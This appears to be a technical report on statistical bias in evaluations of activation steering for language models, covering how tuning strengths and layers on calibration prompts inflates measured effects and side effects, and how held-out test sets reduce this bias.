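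The inflation shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, so reducing B's false advantage from 2.6 points to half a point would take about 540 prompts.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how inflated the top scores on real leaderboards are. The researchers ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the leading score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

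### How comparisons treat methods unequally

If the researcher had also searched five layers for A, they would have underestimated each method's side effects by 2.6 points. The comparison would still have been fair on average, because an error in matching biases a comparison only when it affects one method more than the other.

Methods often differ in how many settings they have to tune. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of side effects on safety, lists both a layer and a steering coefficient for three of its methods (CAA, LAT and PCA), but only a layer for two others (DIM and ACE). In one of its tables, covering three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, a method with a coefficient always has the highest validation score under the standard settings, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Those methods may be better, but they also had more chances of a lucky validation score, and the validation scores alone cannot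 separate the two explanations. A coefficient is a real advantage if it also helps on new prompts. Kelkar and colleagues avoided this imbalance by trying the same eight nonzero strengths for every vector they tuned on a given model.

Two methods can also differ in how erratically their answers change as strength increases, which matters if the researcher stops at the first strength that reaches the target. In the earlier search, the true rate rises from 35% in steps of 5 points, and the researcher stops once 10 of 20 answers show the behaviour. Suppose that under method A, a prompt that starts to show the behaviour continues to show it at every higher strength, while under method B, each answer is drawn independently at every strength. The two methods have the same true response curve and the same costs.

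The search for A stops at an average true rate of 50.4%. The search for B stops at 45.7%, because each new strength gives it another independent chance of a high count. If each point of behaviour reduces accuracy by 0.2 points, B appears to lose about 0.9 points less accuracy than A, even though the researcher applied the same rule to the same number of prompts for both.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how easily they could steer different features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a large set of directions that researchers can often interpret. For each feature, they tried eight positive strengths from 0.25 to 20 on a fixed set of 100 prompts. They used a first-crossing rule, recording the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by at least 10 points.

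That threshold is well above the 3 to 4 points by which the refusal rate varied between phrasings in their pilot runs, so many early crossings are probably real. But the grid of strengths is coarse. For the smaller Gemma model at layer 20, most features crossed at 2, 3 or 5, so a chance crossing one step early would change a feature's recorded strength from 3 to 2. Khan and colleagues also discarded answers that had collapsed into repetition or nonsense, about 24% of the answers at layer 20. A feature that causes more of these failures is therefore measured on fewer answers, which makes its refusal rate noisier and an early chance crossing more likely. Such crossings would distort the study's ranking of features by strength. They would distort a ranking by capability loss only if someone measured the loss at those strengths, since the study leaves side effects to later work.

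Some methods have no strength to tune. Prompting for a behaviour usually gives one effect and one capability score, while a steering method offers a range of strengths to choose from. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* ran prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning at a fixed setting. For each adjustable method, it used the full set of English evaluation prompts to pick the strength with the best combined score for expressing the concept, answering the question and writing fluently. The paper acknowledges that this choice may have made the results somewhat optimistic.

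That optimistic bias would favour activation steering, so it can't explain the study's conclusion that no activation steering method achieved more of the target behaviour than its main prompting baseline without more side effects. The main comparison also plots effect against side effects at every strength tested up to each method's peak effect, so it depends much less on the choice of a single strength.

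In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering methods at equal coherence instead of equal effect. They tuned each method until its answers reached a chosen level of coherence, then compared how strongly the answers expressed traits such as sycophancy. They used 20 evaluation questions per trait and sampled ten answers to each. They searched for the right strength by repeatedly halving the range that contained the target, then interpolated between the two nearest coherence levels. One of their two targets was the average coherence of prompting, which has no strength to tune. They don't mention using separate questions for this search.

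At prompting's level of coherence, their best-performing method scored higher than prompting on all three models:

| Model | Prompting | Best-performing steering method (A-PSR) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.9 |

Here the conversion is reversed. If a method's answers happen to look too coherent on these 20 questions, the search picks too high a strength, and the method's trait score is higher than it would be at the intended coherence. Interpolation makes such errors about as likely in either direction, so they add noise more than bias. Noise might explain the small leads on the Llama models (1.0 and 0.7 points), but probably not the 12-point lead on Qwen.

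The same coherence error would also matter more for some methods than for others. When Heyman and Vandeputte instead used a fixed coherence score of 80 as the target, A-PSR's trait score on Qwen rose from 83.9 to 96.8, while the score for a standard difference-of-averages vector at one layer rose from 34.8 to 74.8.

Copying a target from another method can cause a separate bias. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model until it shows a behaviour on 60% of the calibration prompts, then tunes a steering method to 60% on the same prompts. If the fine-tuning data included those prompts, or the researcher kept the training checkpoint that scored best on them, the 60% is probably inflated. On new prompts, the fine-tuned model might show the behaviour only 50% of the time, while the steering method, tuned by interpolation, still averages about 60%.

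If both methods lose 0.2 points of accuracy per point of behaviour, the fine-tuned model loses 10 points and the steered model loses 12. Steering looks 2 points worse, although the two methods are equally good. This bias works against the method whose strength was tuned. It disappears on average if the researcher fixes the fine-tuned model in advance and keeps the calibration prompts out of its training.

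### What reduces the bias

Testing both methods on the same prompts cancels part of the error. If the prompts are easy to steer with either method, the researcher chooses too low a strength for both, and both look cheaper than they are by a similar amount. Only the difference between the two errors then affects the comparison.

Wang's rule of thumb is that when two language models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about the same as the standard error of one score. With separate questions, it would be about 1.4 times as large. The rule corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' errors. Two steering methods applied to one model might have more similar errors than two different models, or less similar ones if their vectors affect different prompts.

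For the five-layer example, the cancellation changes the result as follows. The figures assume the same correlation between every pair of layers.

| Calibration prompts | Correlation between errors | B's true effect | B's cost | B's false advantage over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 37% | 7.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 0.5 | 41% | 8.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 0.8 | 44% | 8.8 points | 1.2 points |
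| 200 | 0 | 46% | 9.2 points | 0.8 points |

If the prompts happen to be easy or hard to steer, the resulting error cancels fully only if both methods lose accuracy at the same rate as their effect grows. Suppose A loses 0.2 points of accuracy per point of behaviour and B loses 0.4. If the prompts overstate both effects by 8 points, A's accuracy loss for a given effect is understated by 1.6 points and B's by 3.2. The comparison is then off by 1.6 points in B's favour, even though the two effect errors are identical. The error favours the method that loses accuracy faster if the prompts are easy, and the other method if they are hard.

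The way damage grows with the steering effect can also put a noisy method at a disadvantage. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive much the same pattern that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for small α. Behaviour changes in proportion to α and damage grows with α², so damage grows with the square of the effect. Wolf, Wies and colleagues also saw this pattern when they steered two versions of Llama 2 13B towards or away from harmful and racist answers and tested them on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks.

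Take a cost of 0.4E², with the effect and the cost both written as fractions. At a 50% effect, the cost is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 points, the same as before. Now suppose a researcher interpolates to 50% on 20 prompts, so that the true effect varies around 50% with a variance of 0.0125. The average cost is

0.4 × (0.25 + 0.0125) = 0.105

or 10.5 points. The strengths that are too high add more cost than the strengths that are too low save, so noisy matching makes a method look half a point more expensive on average.

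The extra cost from noisy matching partly offsets the selection bias, but it is too small to cancel it in the five-layer example. With the squared cost curve, the slope at 50% is 0.4 instead of 0.2, so each point of missing effect lowers the measured cost by twice as much. The measured cost of B's cheapest layer averages 5.7 points, against 10.5 for A, and B's false advantage grows from 2.6 to 4.8 points. With 200 prompts, the extra cost falls to a tenth, or 0.05 points, while B's false advantage falls only to about a third, or 1.6 points.

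Side effects usually increase faster for each added point of effect near the top of the response curve, so the side effects measured at a 90% target can depend much more on the choice of prompts than those measured at a 50% target. This can happen even though the standard error of a measured rate is smaller at 90%.

### A comparison of compressed models

Bhandari and Wade used an iso-effect comparison to test whether steering does more damage to compressed models. The compression method, quantization, saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. They compared 16-bit models, which they treat as full precision, with 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same models. For each version, they measured the damage from steering at α*, the strength that reaches the target. Their main result is the contrast, the damage to the compressed version minus the damage to the full-precision version. A positive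 contrast means that steering does more damage after compression.

In the main experiment, the researchers steered three models towards a chosen sentiment and used a separate classifier to label the answers negative, neutral or positive. They ran the experiment five times for each model and precision. Each run, or resample, used a new sample of contrasting texts for building the vectors, new prompts for the response curve and new mathematics questions, about 200 for each capability score. Within a resample, the three versions of a model shared these data, but the researchers built a separate vector for each.

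All three versions had the same target, a fraction of the full-precision model's largest effect. The fraction was the first of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 that kept the full-precision model's measured cost below 10 points. The table gives the contrasts in percentage points, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | 8-bit minus full precision | 4-bit minus full precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
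| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

Before collecting data, Bhandari and Wade decided to call two costs equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 3 points of zero. The pooled 8-bit result meets that standard, but the pooled 4-bit result is inconclusive. They present both results as descriptive because their planned analysis covers twelve combinations of model and behaviour, and this one covers only three.

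Compression alone cut 4-bit Mistral's mathematics accuracy from 54.4% to 35.1%, so steering had less accuracy left to remove. The model's large negative contrast therefore does not mean that compression protects it from steering. Even when steering has equal effects on two models, their accuracy losses aren't comparable if the unsteered models start from very different accuracy levels.

Bhandari and Wade locate α* on the response curve and then measure capability there. They do not report measuring the effect at α* on separate prompts, so the claim that the versions have equal effects is based on the same prompts used to set their strengths.

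For sentiment, this probably does not change the conclusion. Steering lowered the full-precision models' scores by only 2 to 5 points on average. Suppose the true drop for a compressed model is 5 points. For the measured drop to be 3 points too small, the model would have to fall 60% short of the target effect if the drop is proportional to the effect, or 37% short if the drop grows with the square of the effect. The choice of prompts is unlikely to cause an average shortfall that large across three models and five resamples.

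Fresh resamples make the result less dependent on one unlucky set of prompts. If the effect is too high in one resample and too low in the next, the resulting errors in cost partly cancel in the average, and the spread between resamples widens the confidence interval. Averaging five independent resamples reduces the random error by a factor of about 2.2.

Resampling does not remove an error that goes in the same direction every time. If the researcher in the five-layer example drew 20 new prompts, searched all five layers again and kept the cheapest, B would again look 2.6 points cheaper on average. Repeating this five times would only estimate that wrong difference more precisely. Resampling also does not remove the error from a sentiment classifier that consistently misreads one version's answers, or from noisy matching on a curved cost function.

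The rule for accepting a target level might introduce an error of this kind, although the paper does not discuss it. Bhandari and Wade accept a level only if the full-precision model's measured cost is below 10 points. That measurement contains random error, so a level is more likely to be accepted when the error makes its cost look low. The accepted full-precision costs would therefore be slightly too low on average. The compressed models don't have to pass the same test, so the contrasts would make compression look slightly more harmful than it is.

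This bias grows as the true cost approaches the limit. Suppose the measured cost has a standard error of 3 points. Keeping only measurements below 10 points lowers their average by 0.3 points if the true full-precision cost is 5 points, and by 1.3 points if it is 8. For sentiment, with costs of 2 to 5 points, the bias is probably small. It would also create an apparent difference between full precision and 8-bit compression, so it cannot have produced the finding that compression makes no difference.

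The target also depends on the largest effect on the full-precision curve. Chance tends to inflate a maximum, so the target is probably somewhat higher than intended. But all three versions have to reach the same target, so the inflation should mostly affect them together.

The method failed when Bhandari and Wade applied it to reasoning length in four models, with about ten prompts at each strength. Their rule defined the largest effect as the one furthest from the unsteered level. At very high strengths, every answer failed and the median length counted as zero. For three of the models, zero was further from the unsteered length than any successful lengthening, so it counted as the largest effect. The targets for those models were therefore below the unsteered length, even though the curve was supposed to measure longer answers. For the fourth model, Mistral, the largest effect came from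 answers that ran on towards the length limit.

With the target at half of the largest effect, the crossing fell in the collapse in all 60 runs. There, answers go from working to complete failure between two neighbouring strengths, and α* is interpolated between them. The average cost was 8 points where fewer than 5% of answers failed at the strengths on either side, and 53 points where at least 30% failed. A slight change in the prompts can move the crossing along this drop, so the linear conversion from effect error to cost error no longer works.

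Bhandari and Wade repaired the rule by excluding every strength at which more than 10% of answers failed. Steering at the new targets lowered the capability scores of the full-precision versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral by between 0.6 and 2.3 points. However, Bhandari and Wade had picked the strengths for measuring capability before they made this repair. For Qwen and Gemma, the new crossings lie about two to four grid steps from the nearest measurement, so these drops depend heavily on interpolation.

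The acceptance rule may matter much more for length than for sentiment. Under every version of the repair, Llama failed the rule in at least one of the five resamples. Its average capability loss was 2.1 points at full precision and 23.1 points at 8 bits, and the 8-bit losses had a standard deviation of almost 33 points. If the full-precision losses varied as widely, a rule that kept only those below 10 points would produce a large gap even if both versions of the model were equally fragile. Bhandari and Wade report the length losses only descriptively. To tell how much of the gap comes from compression, they would need separate capability measurements at the repaired targets, without a limit on the full-precision loss.

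## Whether one tuned number can overfit

One could argue that reusing the calibration prompts should do almost no harm when a researcher tunes only the steering strength. A large network can memorise its training examples because it has billions of adjustable weights. The steering strength is one number that affects every prompt at once, so nobody can use it to fit the quirks of individual prompts. On this argument, one number has little freedom to fit noise, so tuning it should add little optimism to the measured effect.

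The earlier example, in which each prompt has its own threshold strength, supports part of this argument. A researcher who could see the true response curve could pick, from all possible strengths, the one at which the measured effect is most exaggerated. With n prompts, the exaggeration would average a little under 0.63/√n, which is about 13 percentage points for 20 prompts and 4 for 200. A finer search could not increase it, because the researcher can already choose any strength. An honest researcher who sets the strength by interpolating to a target would get almost no exaggeration on average.

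However, the error can be large even when optimism is small. With 20 prompts, the held-out effect still has a standard error of 11 points around the target. The argument therefore holds for the average over many experiments, but any one experiment can still miss the target by that much.

### How much researchers tune

The argument also depends on the researcher tuning only the strength, and researchers often tune other settings too. Kelkar and colleagues tried negative as well as positive strengths, so their tuning also chose the sign. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tuned the layer at which they read activations to build a vector, the layer at which they added it, and the strength. For most of their methods they tried four depths for each of the two layers, giving 16 pairs. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, compared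 eleven choices of which tokens to steer.

Optimism grows slowly with the number of settings searched. If all settings are equally good and their errors are independent, it rises from 1.54 standard errors with ten settings to about 2.9 with 320 (for example, ten strengths, two signs and 16 pairs of layers).

Neighbouring strengths add even less, because their errors are similar. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), the accuracy of a small Llama model on two reasoning tests changed smoothly across six strengths from 0 to 0.5, and a broad range of strengths beat no steering. A smooth curve suggests that sampling error also changes little from one strength to the next. The errors at two different layers may be much less similar.

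A bigger problem for the argument is that many studies choose a separate strength for each concept. They have a reason to. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that when a concept steers badly at a shared default strength, the vector may be weak or the default may simply be wrong for that concept. But the prompts for each choice are few:

- *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) used ten instructions per concept in one of its experiments, five to choose among 14 strengths and the other five to score the result.
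- *Steering LLMs?* (2026) drew 20 instructions for each pair of a feature and its label, and chose among 20 strengths separately for each pair. Prompting has no strength to choose, so its score is a plain average over the same instructions. If the steering scores come from the instructions used for the choice, they contain optimism that the prompting scores do not.

Averaging over many concepts does not remove this optimism if the strength is picked separately for each concept. Suppose a benchmark has 500 concepts with ten yes-or-no prompts each, and five strengths all have a true rate of 50% on every concept, with independent errors. A researcher who picks one strength for the whole benchmark compares rates based on 5,000 answers, and the best rate is too high by about 0.8 points. A researcher who picks a strength for each concept tunes 500 numbers, each by comparing rates based on only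 ten answers. Each concept's best rate is then too high by about 18 points on average, and so is the average over all 500 concepts.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* scores each concept on 20 prompts, but it leaves far less room for overfitting because each method uses one strength for all concepts. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) goes further, using one fixed setting with no tuning for individual concepts. It warns that choosing the best strength for each concept can hide how sensitive a method is to its strength.

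### Raj's held-out test

Raj measured how well tuned steering effects carry over to new questions. The experiments covered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

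Each question offered two answers, one of which matched the behaviour. If z⁺ is the model's raw score for the matching answer and z⁻ its raw score for the other, the behaviour score is

π = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

π is the probability of the matching answer when the model has to pick one of the two. The gain is the average change in π caused by steering, counted as positive when it goes in the intended direction.

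Raj chose the layer and then the strength on the calibration questions, before running the test questions. He scanned every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, took the nine layers centred on the most responsive one, and tried nine strengths on each, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. He kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. For each direction and each of three limits on lost accuracy, he then chose the strength at that layer that gave the largest gain within the limit.

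This produced 109 different nonzero settings. Their mean gain was 0.125 on the calibration questions and 0.124 on the test questions, so the average inflation was about a tenth of a percentage point. Each setting's gain differed between the two sets by 0.019 on average, and the rank correlation between calibration and test gains was 0.945.

That is good evidence for the low-freedom argument, because Raj tuned the layer as well as the strength and still found almost no average optimism. The accuracy limits probably helped keep optimism low. If they had never affected the choice of strength, all three limits would have led to the same strength, giving at most 56 different settings, one for each model, behaviour and direction. There were 109, so the limits must often have affected the choice, which reduced the influence of luck on the behavioural questions.

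The rank correlation adds little evidence against overfitting, because it compares only the order of the settings and would still be 0.945 if every calibration gain were 20% too high. The 109 comparisons are also not fully independent. Raj split each behaviour's questions once and used the same split for all four models, so the comparisons all use the same seven pairs of question sets. If the test questions happened to be slightly more responsive to steering than the calibration questions, that could hide some inflation.

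The result also depends on how much data Raj had and how he scored it. His calibration and test sets had 68 to 300 questions each. If the average difference of 0.019 comes from sampling error in the two sets, the gain on a single question has a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. The mean gain on a set of 20 such questions would then have a standard error of about 4 points, compared with less than 2 for a typical set in his study.

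Yes-or-no scores for free-form answers would be even noisier. When steering moves the probability of an answer from 0.45 to 0.55, Raj's score changes by 0.1, whereas a yes-or-no score either stays the same or flips. Suppose steering switches 30% of prompts to the behaviour and 5% away from it. The true gain is 25 percentage points, but an estimate from 20 prompts has a standard error of 12 points. We can therefore infer little from Raj's close agreement about how far a strength tuned on 20 free-form prompts will miss its target. His tests of open-ended answers also gave less consistent results.

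### Why the accuracy limits held up less well

The same settings often failed when Raj checked their accuracy on new questions. He used three multiple-choice benchmarks, which were MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday event. A setting passed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its accuracy change stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks and the lower bound on its behavioural gain was above zero.

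At a limit of 1 percentage point, 9 of 24 nonzero settings passed both tests, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept a clear gain in behaviour, so most failures were on the other test.

Raj chose these settings only if they met their accuracy limits on the selection questions, so if he had reported accuracy on those same questions, the pass rate would have been 100% at every limit. The "50%" in the results table for methods A and B has the same problem, except that here the researcher fixes a pass mark in advance instead of a target effect.

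Some of the failures probably come from selection. Of the strengths that passed, Raj chose the one with the largest gain. This favours settings close to the limit on accuracy loss, and some of those pass by luck. A setting whose true accuracy loss gives it a 50% chance of passing still has only a 50% chance on new questions, even if it passed the first time.

But a setting can also fail without any real loss of accuracy, because the confidence bound is strict. Suppose steering corrects the model's answers on 1% of questions and makes them wrong on another 1%, so that average accuracy stays the same. With 1,500 new questions, the lower bound is about 0.7 points below the measured change. A measured drop of 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, would then fail the 1-point limit. Raj had 1,500 new questions for two of the benchmarks and 1,172 for the third. If the three errors are independent,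 this harmless setting passes all three tests only about 41% of the time. At the 3-point limit, it almost always passes.

So strict bounds alone could produce a pass rate close to 9 in 24. Raj also warns that low survival at the 1-point limit may partly reflect conservative bounds. Strict bounds explain less at the 3-point limit, where 11 of the 55 settings still failed on accuracy. Real losses near the limit, together with some lucky selection, are more likely causes there. Comparing the average accuracy loss on the selection questions with the loss on the new ones would separate the two explanations, because an average loss does not depend on where the confidence bound falls.

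### Best scores and held-out scores

Ye and colleagues provide a way to estimate the leakage when researchers report the best score from a search. They wanted to know which activations make the best steering vectors. One source was the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the model answers. Another was the average over all the tokens of a finished answer that shows the behaviour. A third, which they call hybrid, was the last token of a text that combines an instruction, three worked examples and an unfinished answer.

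The experiments covered 20 targets on three models, including mentioning coffee, sounding angry and refusing to answer. Each target had between 70 and 100 evaluation questions, and a language model judged whether each answer showed the target and was still readable. The main scores are the best success rates over the whole grid of layers and strengths, measured on these same questions.

As a check, Ye and colleagues randomly split the questions into validation and test parts five times. They chose both layers and the strength on the validation part, separately for each target and method, and scored the result on the test part. The table compares the advantage of the two prompt-based sources over finished answers in the main results and in this check. The advantages in the main results are differences between the paper's reported success rates.

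| Model | Source | Advantage in best scores | Advantage on held-out questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt only | 21.7 points | 19.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hybrid | 27.0 points | 25.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt only | 31.3 points | 28.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hybrid | 44.7 points | 41.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt only | 30.5 points | 28.1 points | 2.4 points |
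| Gemma-2-9B | Hybrid | 34.4 points | 32.0 points | 2.4 points |

The advantage shrinks by 2.4 points on average, or roughly 8%. The paper's conclusion still holds because the smallest held-out advantage is almost 20 points, but a drop of this size would make a claim that one source beats another by 2 points unreliable.

The shrinkage is only a rough measure of leakage. Ye and colleagues used fewer questions to choose the settings in the check, so some of those settings may actually be worse, which would make the leakage look larger than it is. But any inflation that the two sources share cancels out of the advantage, so the individual success rates could be inflated by more than 2.4 points. Ye and colleagues caution that their best scores may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

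Both sources in each comparison went through the same search, yet the better source lost more in all six comparisons. The same search can therefore inflate two sources' results by different amounts. This may be because success rates near 50% vary more by chance than the low rates of the finished-answer vectors. The six results are not independent, though, because they share questions and, within each model, the same baseline.

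### When ten prompts choose the strength

The leakage is larger in Bao and colleagues' experiments on the AxBench benchmark, which tests whether steering can bring a given concept into a model's answers. A language model judges how well each answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and combines the three into a score from 0 to 2. Each concept has ten test instructions.

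The usual method is to train a vector and then choose its strength from 14 values, separately for each concept. Bao and colleagues scored this method in two ways. For the "fair" score, they chose the strength on five of the ten instructions and scored the method on the other five. For the "oracle" score, they chose the strength on all the test instructions. They compared both scores with those of their own method, joint training, which learns the strength together with the vector, so no strength has to be chosen afterwards.

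| Model and training objective | Fair score | Oracle score | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, preference objective | 0.877 | 1.022 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, language-modelling objective | 0.798 | 0.952 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, preference objective | 0.947 | 1.138 | 0.982 |

Choosing the strength on the test instructions raises the score by 17% to 20%. It also reverses the ranking in every row, since joint training beats the usual method on fair scores but loses to it on oracle scores.

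Part of this gap may come from choosing the fair strength on fewer prompts, as in the five-split check. But searching over the strength alone, without layers or signs, is enough to change which method wins. The results cover 500 concepts for Gemma and 100 for Qwen, so luck with a few concepts cannot explain the gap.

The fair scores are noisy too. Across ten random splits of the instructions for the Gemma model, they ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Joint training's lead of 0.009 in that row is therefore too small to show which method is better, but its lead of 0.121 in the second row is more convincing.

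Even a small error in the strength can greatly affect capability. Bao and colleagues took vectors from joint training with the language-modelling objective, reduced their strengths to 80% and then 50%, and measured accuracy on a shortened version of GSM8K. The table gives averages over 50 concepts for vectors applied to every token.

| Model | Full strength | 80% | 50% | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
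| Gemma-2-2B | 10.7% | 16.7% | 33.6% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.6% | 32.4% | 75.2% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.6% | 32.7% | 82.0% | 97.0% |

For the two larger models, cutting the strength by a fifth raises accuracy by 24 to 26 points. Suppose that near the target, each 1% increase in strength raises the measured behaviour by 1 point. With 20 prompts, the standard error of 11 points then corresponds to an 11% error in the strength. If accuracy changes linearly between full strength and 80%, that error shifts the Gemma-2-9B result by about 13 points. So even if a single tuned number has little freedom to fit noise, an error in it can greatly change the measured loss of capability.

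### When the benchmark is the population

Another possible defense of reusing prompts is that the benchmark is the whole population of interest. If so, choosing the prompts introduces no sampling error, and a 50% effect on the benchmark is the effect on the whole population.

For some claims, it is fine to set the strength and measure its effect on the same prompts. A company that runs the same 200 prompts through a model every night may only need to know what happens on those 200. A researcher who wants to show that a vector can produce a behaviour at all needs only one strength and one set of prompts where it does. Ye and colleagues present their best scores as a measure of steering potential, and those scores need no correction as a record of the best result on their questions. An iso-effect comparison can support a similar claim, such as that method A lost 7 points to reach 50% on these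 prompts and method B lost 10.

These claims hold only if the researcher tunes on the whole benchmark and the answers are repeatable. If they tune on only 20 of its 200 prompts and claim a 50% effect on all 200, the standard error falls only from 11.2 to 10.6 points, because the other 180 prompts are still new. In Miller's even-spread example, sampling one new answer to each of the same 20 prompts gives a rate with a standard error of 9 points. A model that always gives its most likely answer avoids this sampling error.

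Comparing results between papers requires a shared benchmark, which is not always available. *Beyond Steering Vector* reports that AxBench does not publish its list of held-out concepts, so it had to select its own. It took the scores of competing methods from earlier papers, which used different evaluation procedures. Even accurate scores on one list of concepts may not show which method would do best on another.

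The defence does not cover claims that steering makes a model less sycophantic in general, or that one method will have smaller side effects than another for a user with different prompts. It also applies poorly to benchmarks whose prompts are a sample. AxBench draws its ten instructions for each concept at random from AlpacaEval, a larger collection, and a different draw could favour a different strength.

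## How to keep the reported effect on held-out prompts

A claim about new prompts needs test prompts that had no influence on the steering strength. Researchers call such prompts "held out", but a prompt can be held out from one choice and not from another. Ye and colleagues built their steering vectors without the evaluation questions they call held out, but they used those same questions to choose the strengths behind their main scores. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses its "held-out development set" to choose the layer, the strength and its sign, so the set consists of what this report calls calibration prompts.

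A test prompt is held out only if drawing a different one could not have changed the steering strength. This is not quite enough, because a test prompt may have no influence on the strength and still share the chance features of the calibration prompts that affected which strength was chosen.

### Near-copies of the calibration prompts

Suppose a researcher interpolates to a target τ on calibration prompts with sampling error ε₁, so that the true effect is τ − ε₁. Test prompts with sampling error ε₂ then give a measured effect of τ − ε₁ + ε₂. If the two errors have the same spread and a correlation r, ε₂ averages rε₁, and

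average measured effect = τ − (1 − r) × ε₁

The test prompts therefore show only a fraction 1 − r of the miss. If the target is 50%, the calibration prompts are 8 points too easy, and r is 0.5, the true effect is 42% but the test averages 46%.

New answers to old prompts are one such case. Here r is the share of the error variance that comes from the prompts. In Miller's even-spread example, r is a third with one answer per prompt, so a second run would show two thirds of the miss. With ten answers per prompt in both runs, the total error is smaller, but r rises to 0.83, so the second run would show only a sixth of the remaining miss. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the second run shows none of the miss.

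Error bars will also be too narrow if the researcher counts repeated answers to the same prompt as separate observations. With ten answers to each of 20 prompts, the standard error would appear to be 3.5 points, when the correct figure in the even-spread example is 7.1. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, handles this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times. It redraws whole groups of related answers instead of single ones.

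Paraphrases cause a milder version of the same problem. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that allowing for the shared questions raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That increase implies an average correlation of about 0.28 between the model's scores on two versions of a question. Shared material mattered less on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, where the same correction raised the standard error from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

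Prompts from one template probably behave like the translations. For example, a researcher might have 40 prompts, four from each of ten templates, with a correlation of 0.28 within a template. If the researcher puts two prompts from each template in the calibration half and two in the test half, the errors of the two halves have a correlation of 0.44.

| Test set | r | Share of the miss it shows |
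|---|---|---|
| The same answers to the same prompts | 1 | none |
| New answers to the same prompts, one per prompt | 0.33 | 67% |
| New answers to the same prompts, ten per prompt | 0.83 | 17% |
| Other prompts from the same ten templates | 0.44 | 56% |
| Prompts from new templates | 0 | all |

Splitting by template, with five whole templates in each half, removes the correlation. It also raises the standard error of each half from 12.6 to 15.2 points, because each half now covers fewer templates. The 12.6-point figure is misleading as a guide to how the model behaves on prompts from other templates.

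### Choices that use the test prompts indirectly

Test prompts can affect the result even if the researcher never tunes the strength on them, probably most often because the researcher checks results on them repeatedly. Checking does no harm if nothing changes afterwards. But suppose the researcher tests a frozen setting, dislikes the result, tries another layer, tests again, and reports the best of ten rounds. Even if the researcher calibrated the strength on separate prompts in each round, they used the test prompts to choose which round to report. If the ten settings are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reported effect is about 12 points too high with 20 test prompts and 3 points too high with 280.

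Information from the test prompts can also leak into the scoring rule. For example, a judge might rate each answer for sycophancy from 0 to 100, with the researcher counting answers above a cut-off as sycophantic. If the researcher sets the cut-off at the median rating of the test answers for each steering strength, the rate will always be 50%. The researcher should therefore choose the cut-off using the calibration prompts or human ratings of other answers.

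Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) face this problem in *AXBENCH* when they test how well methods detect a concept in a text. One of their measures, F1, needs a cut-off between "present" and "absent", and they choose the cut-off that gives the highest F1. If they choose it on the same passages they score, as their description suggests, the F1 values are somewhat too high. Their main measure, the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than a passage without it, avoids the problem because it needs no cut-off.

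The choice of steering strength can also depend on the test prompts through the target level, even if the strength is tuned on separate calibration prompts. Suppose prompting produces a behaviour 50% of the time across all prompts of this kind, but 58% of the time on the test prompts because they happen to elicit it more easily. A researcher who wants to match prompting then tunes steering to 58% on the calibration prompts. If those prompts introduce no error, steering's true rate is also 58%. If each extra point of behaviour lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, steering loses 1.6 points more accuracy than it would at 50%.

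Measuring prompting on the calibration prompts solves this problem. Suppose those prompts are too easy and raise the measured effect of both methods by 8 points. If prompting has a true effect of 50%, it measures 58% on them. The researcher then tunes steering until it also measures 58%, which gives it a true effect of 50%. The researcher can then run both methods on the test prompts to check that their effects match.

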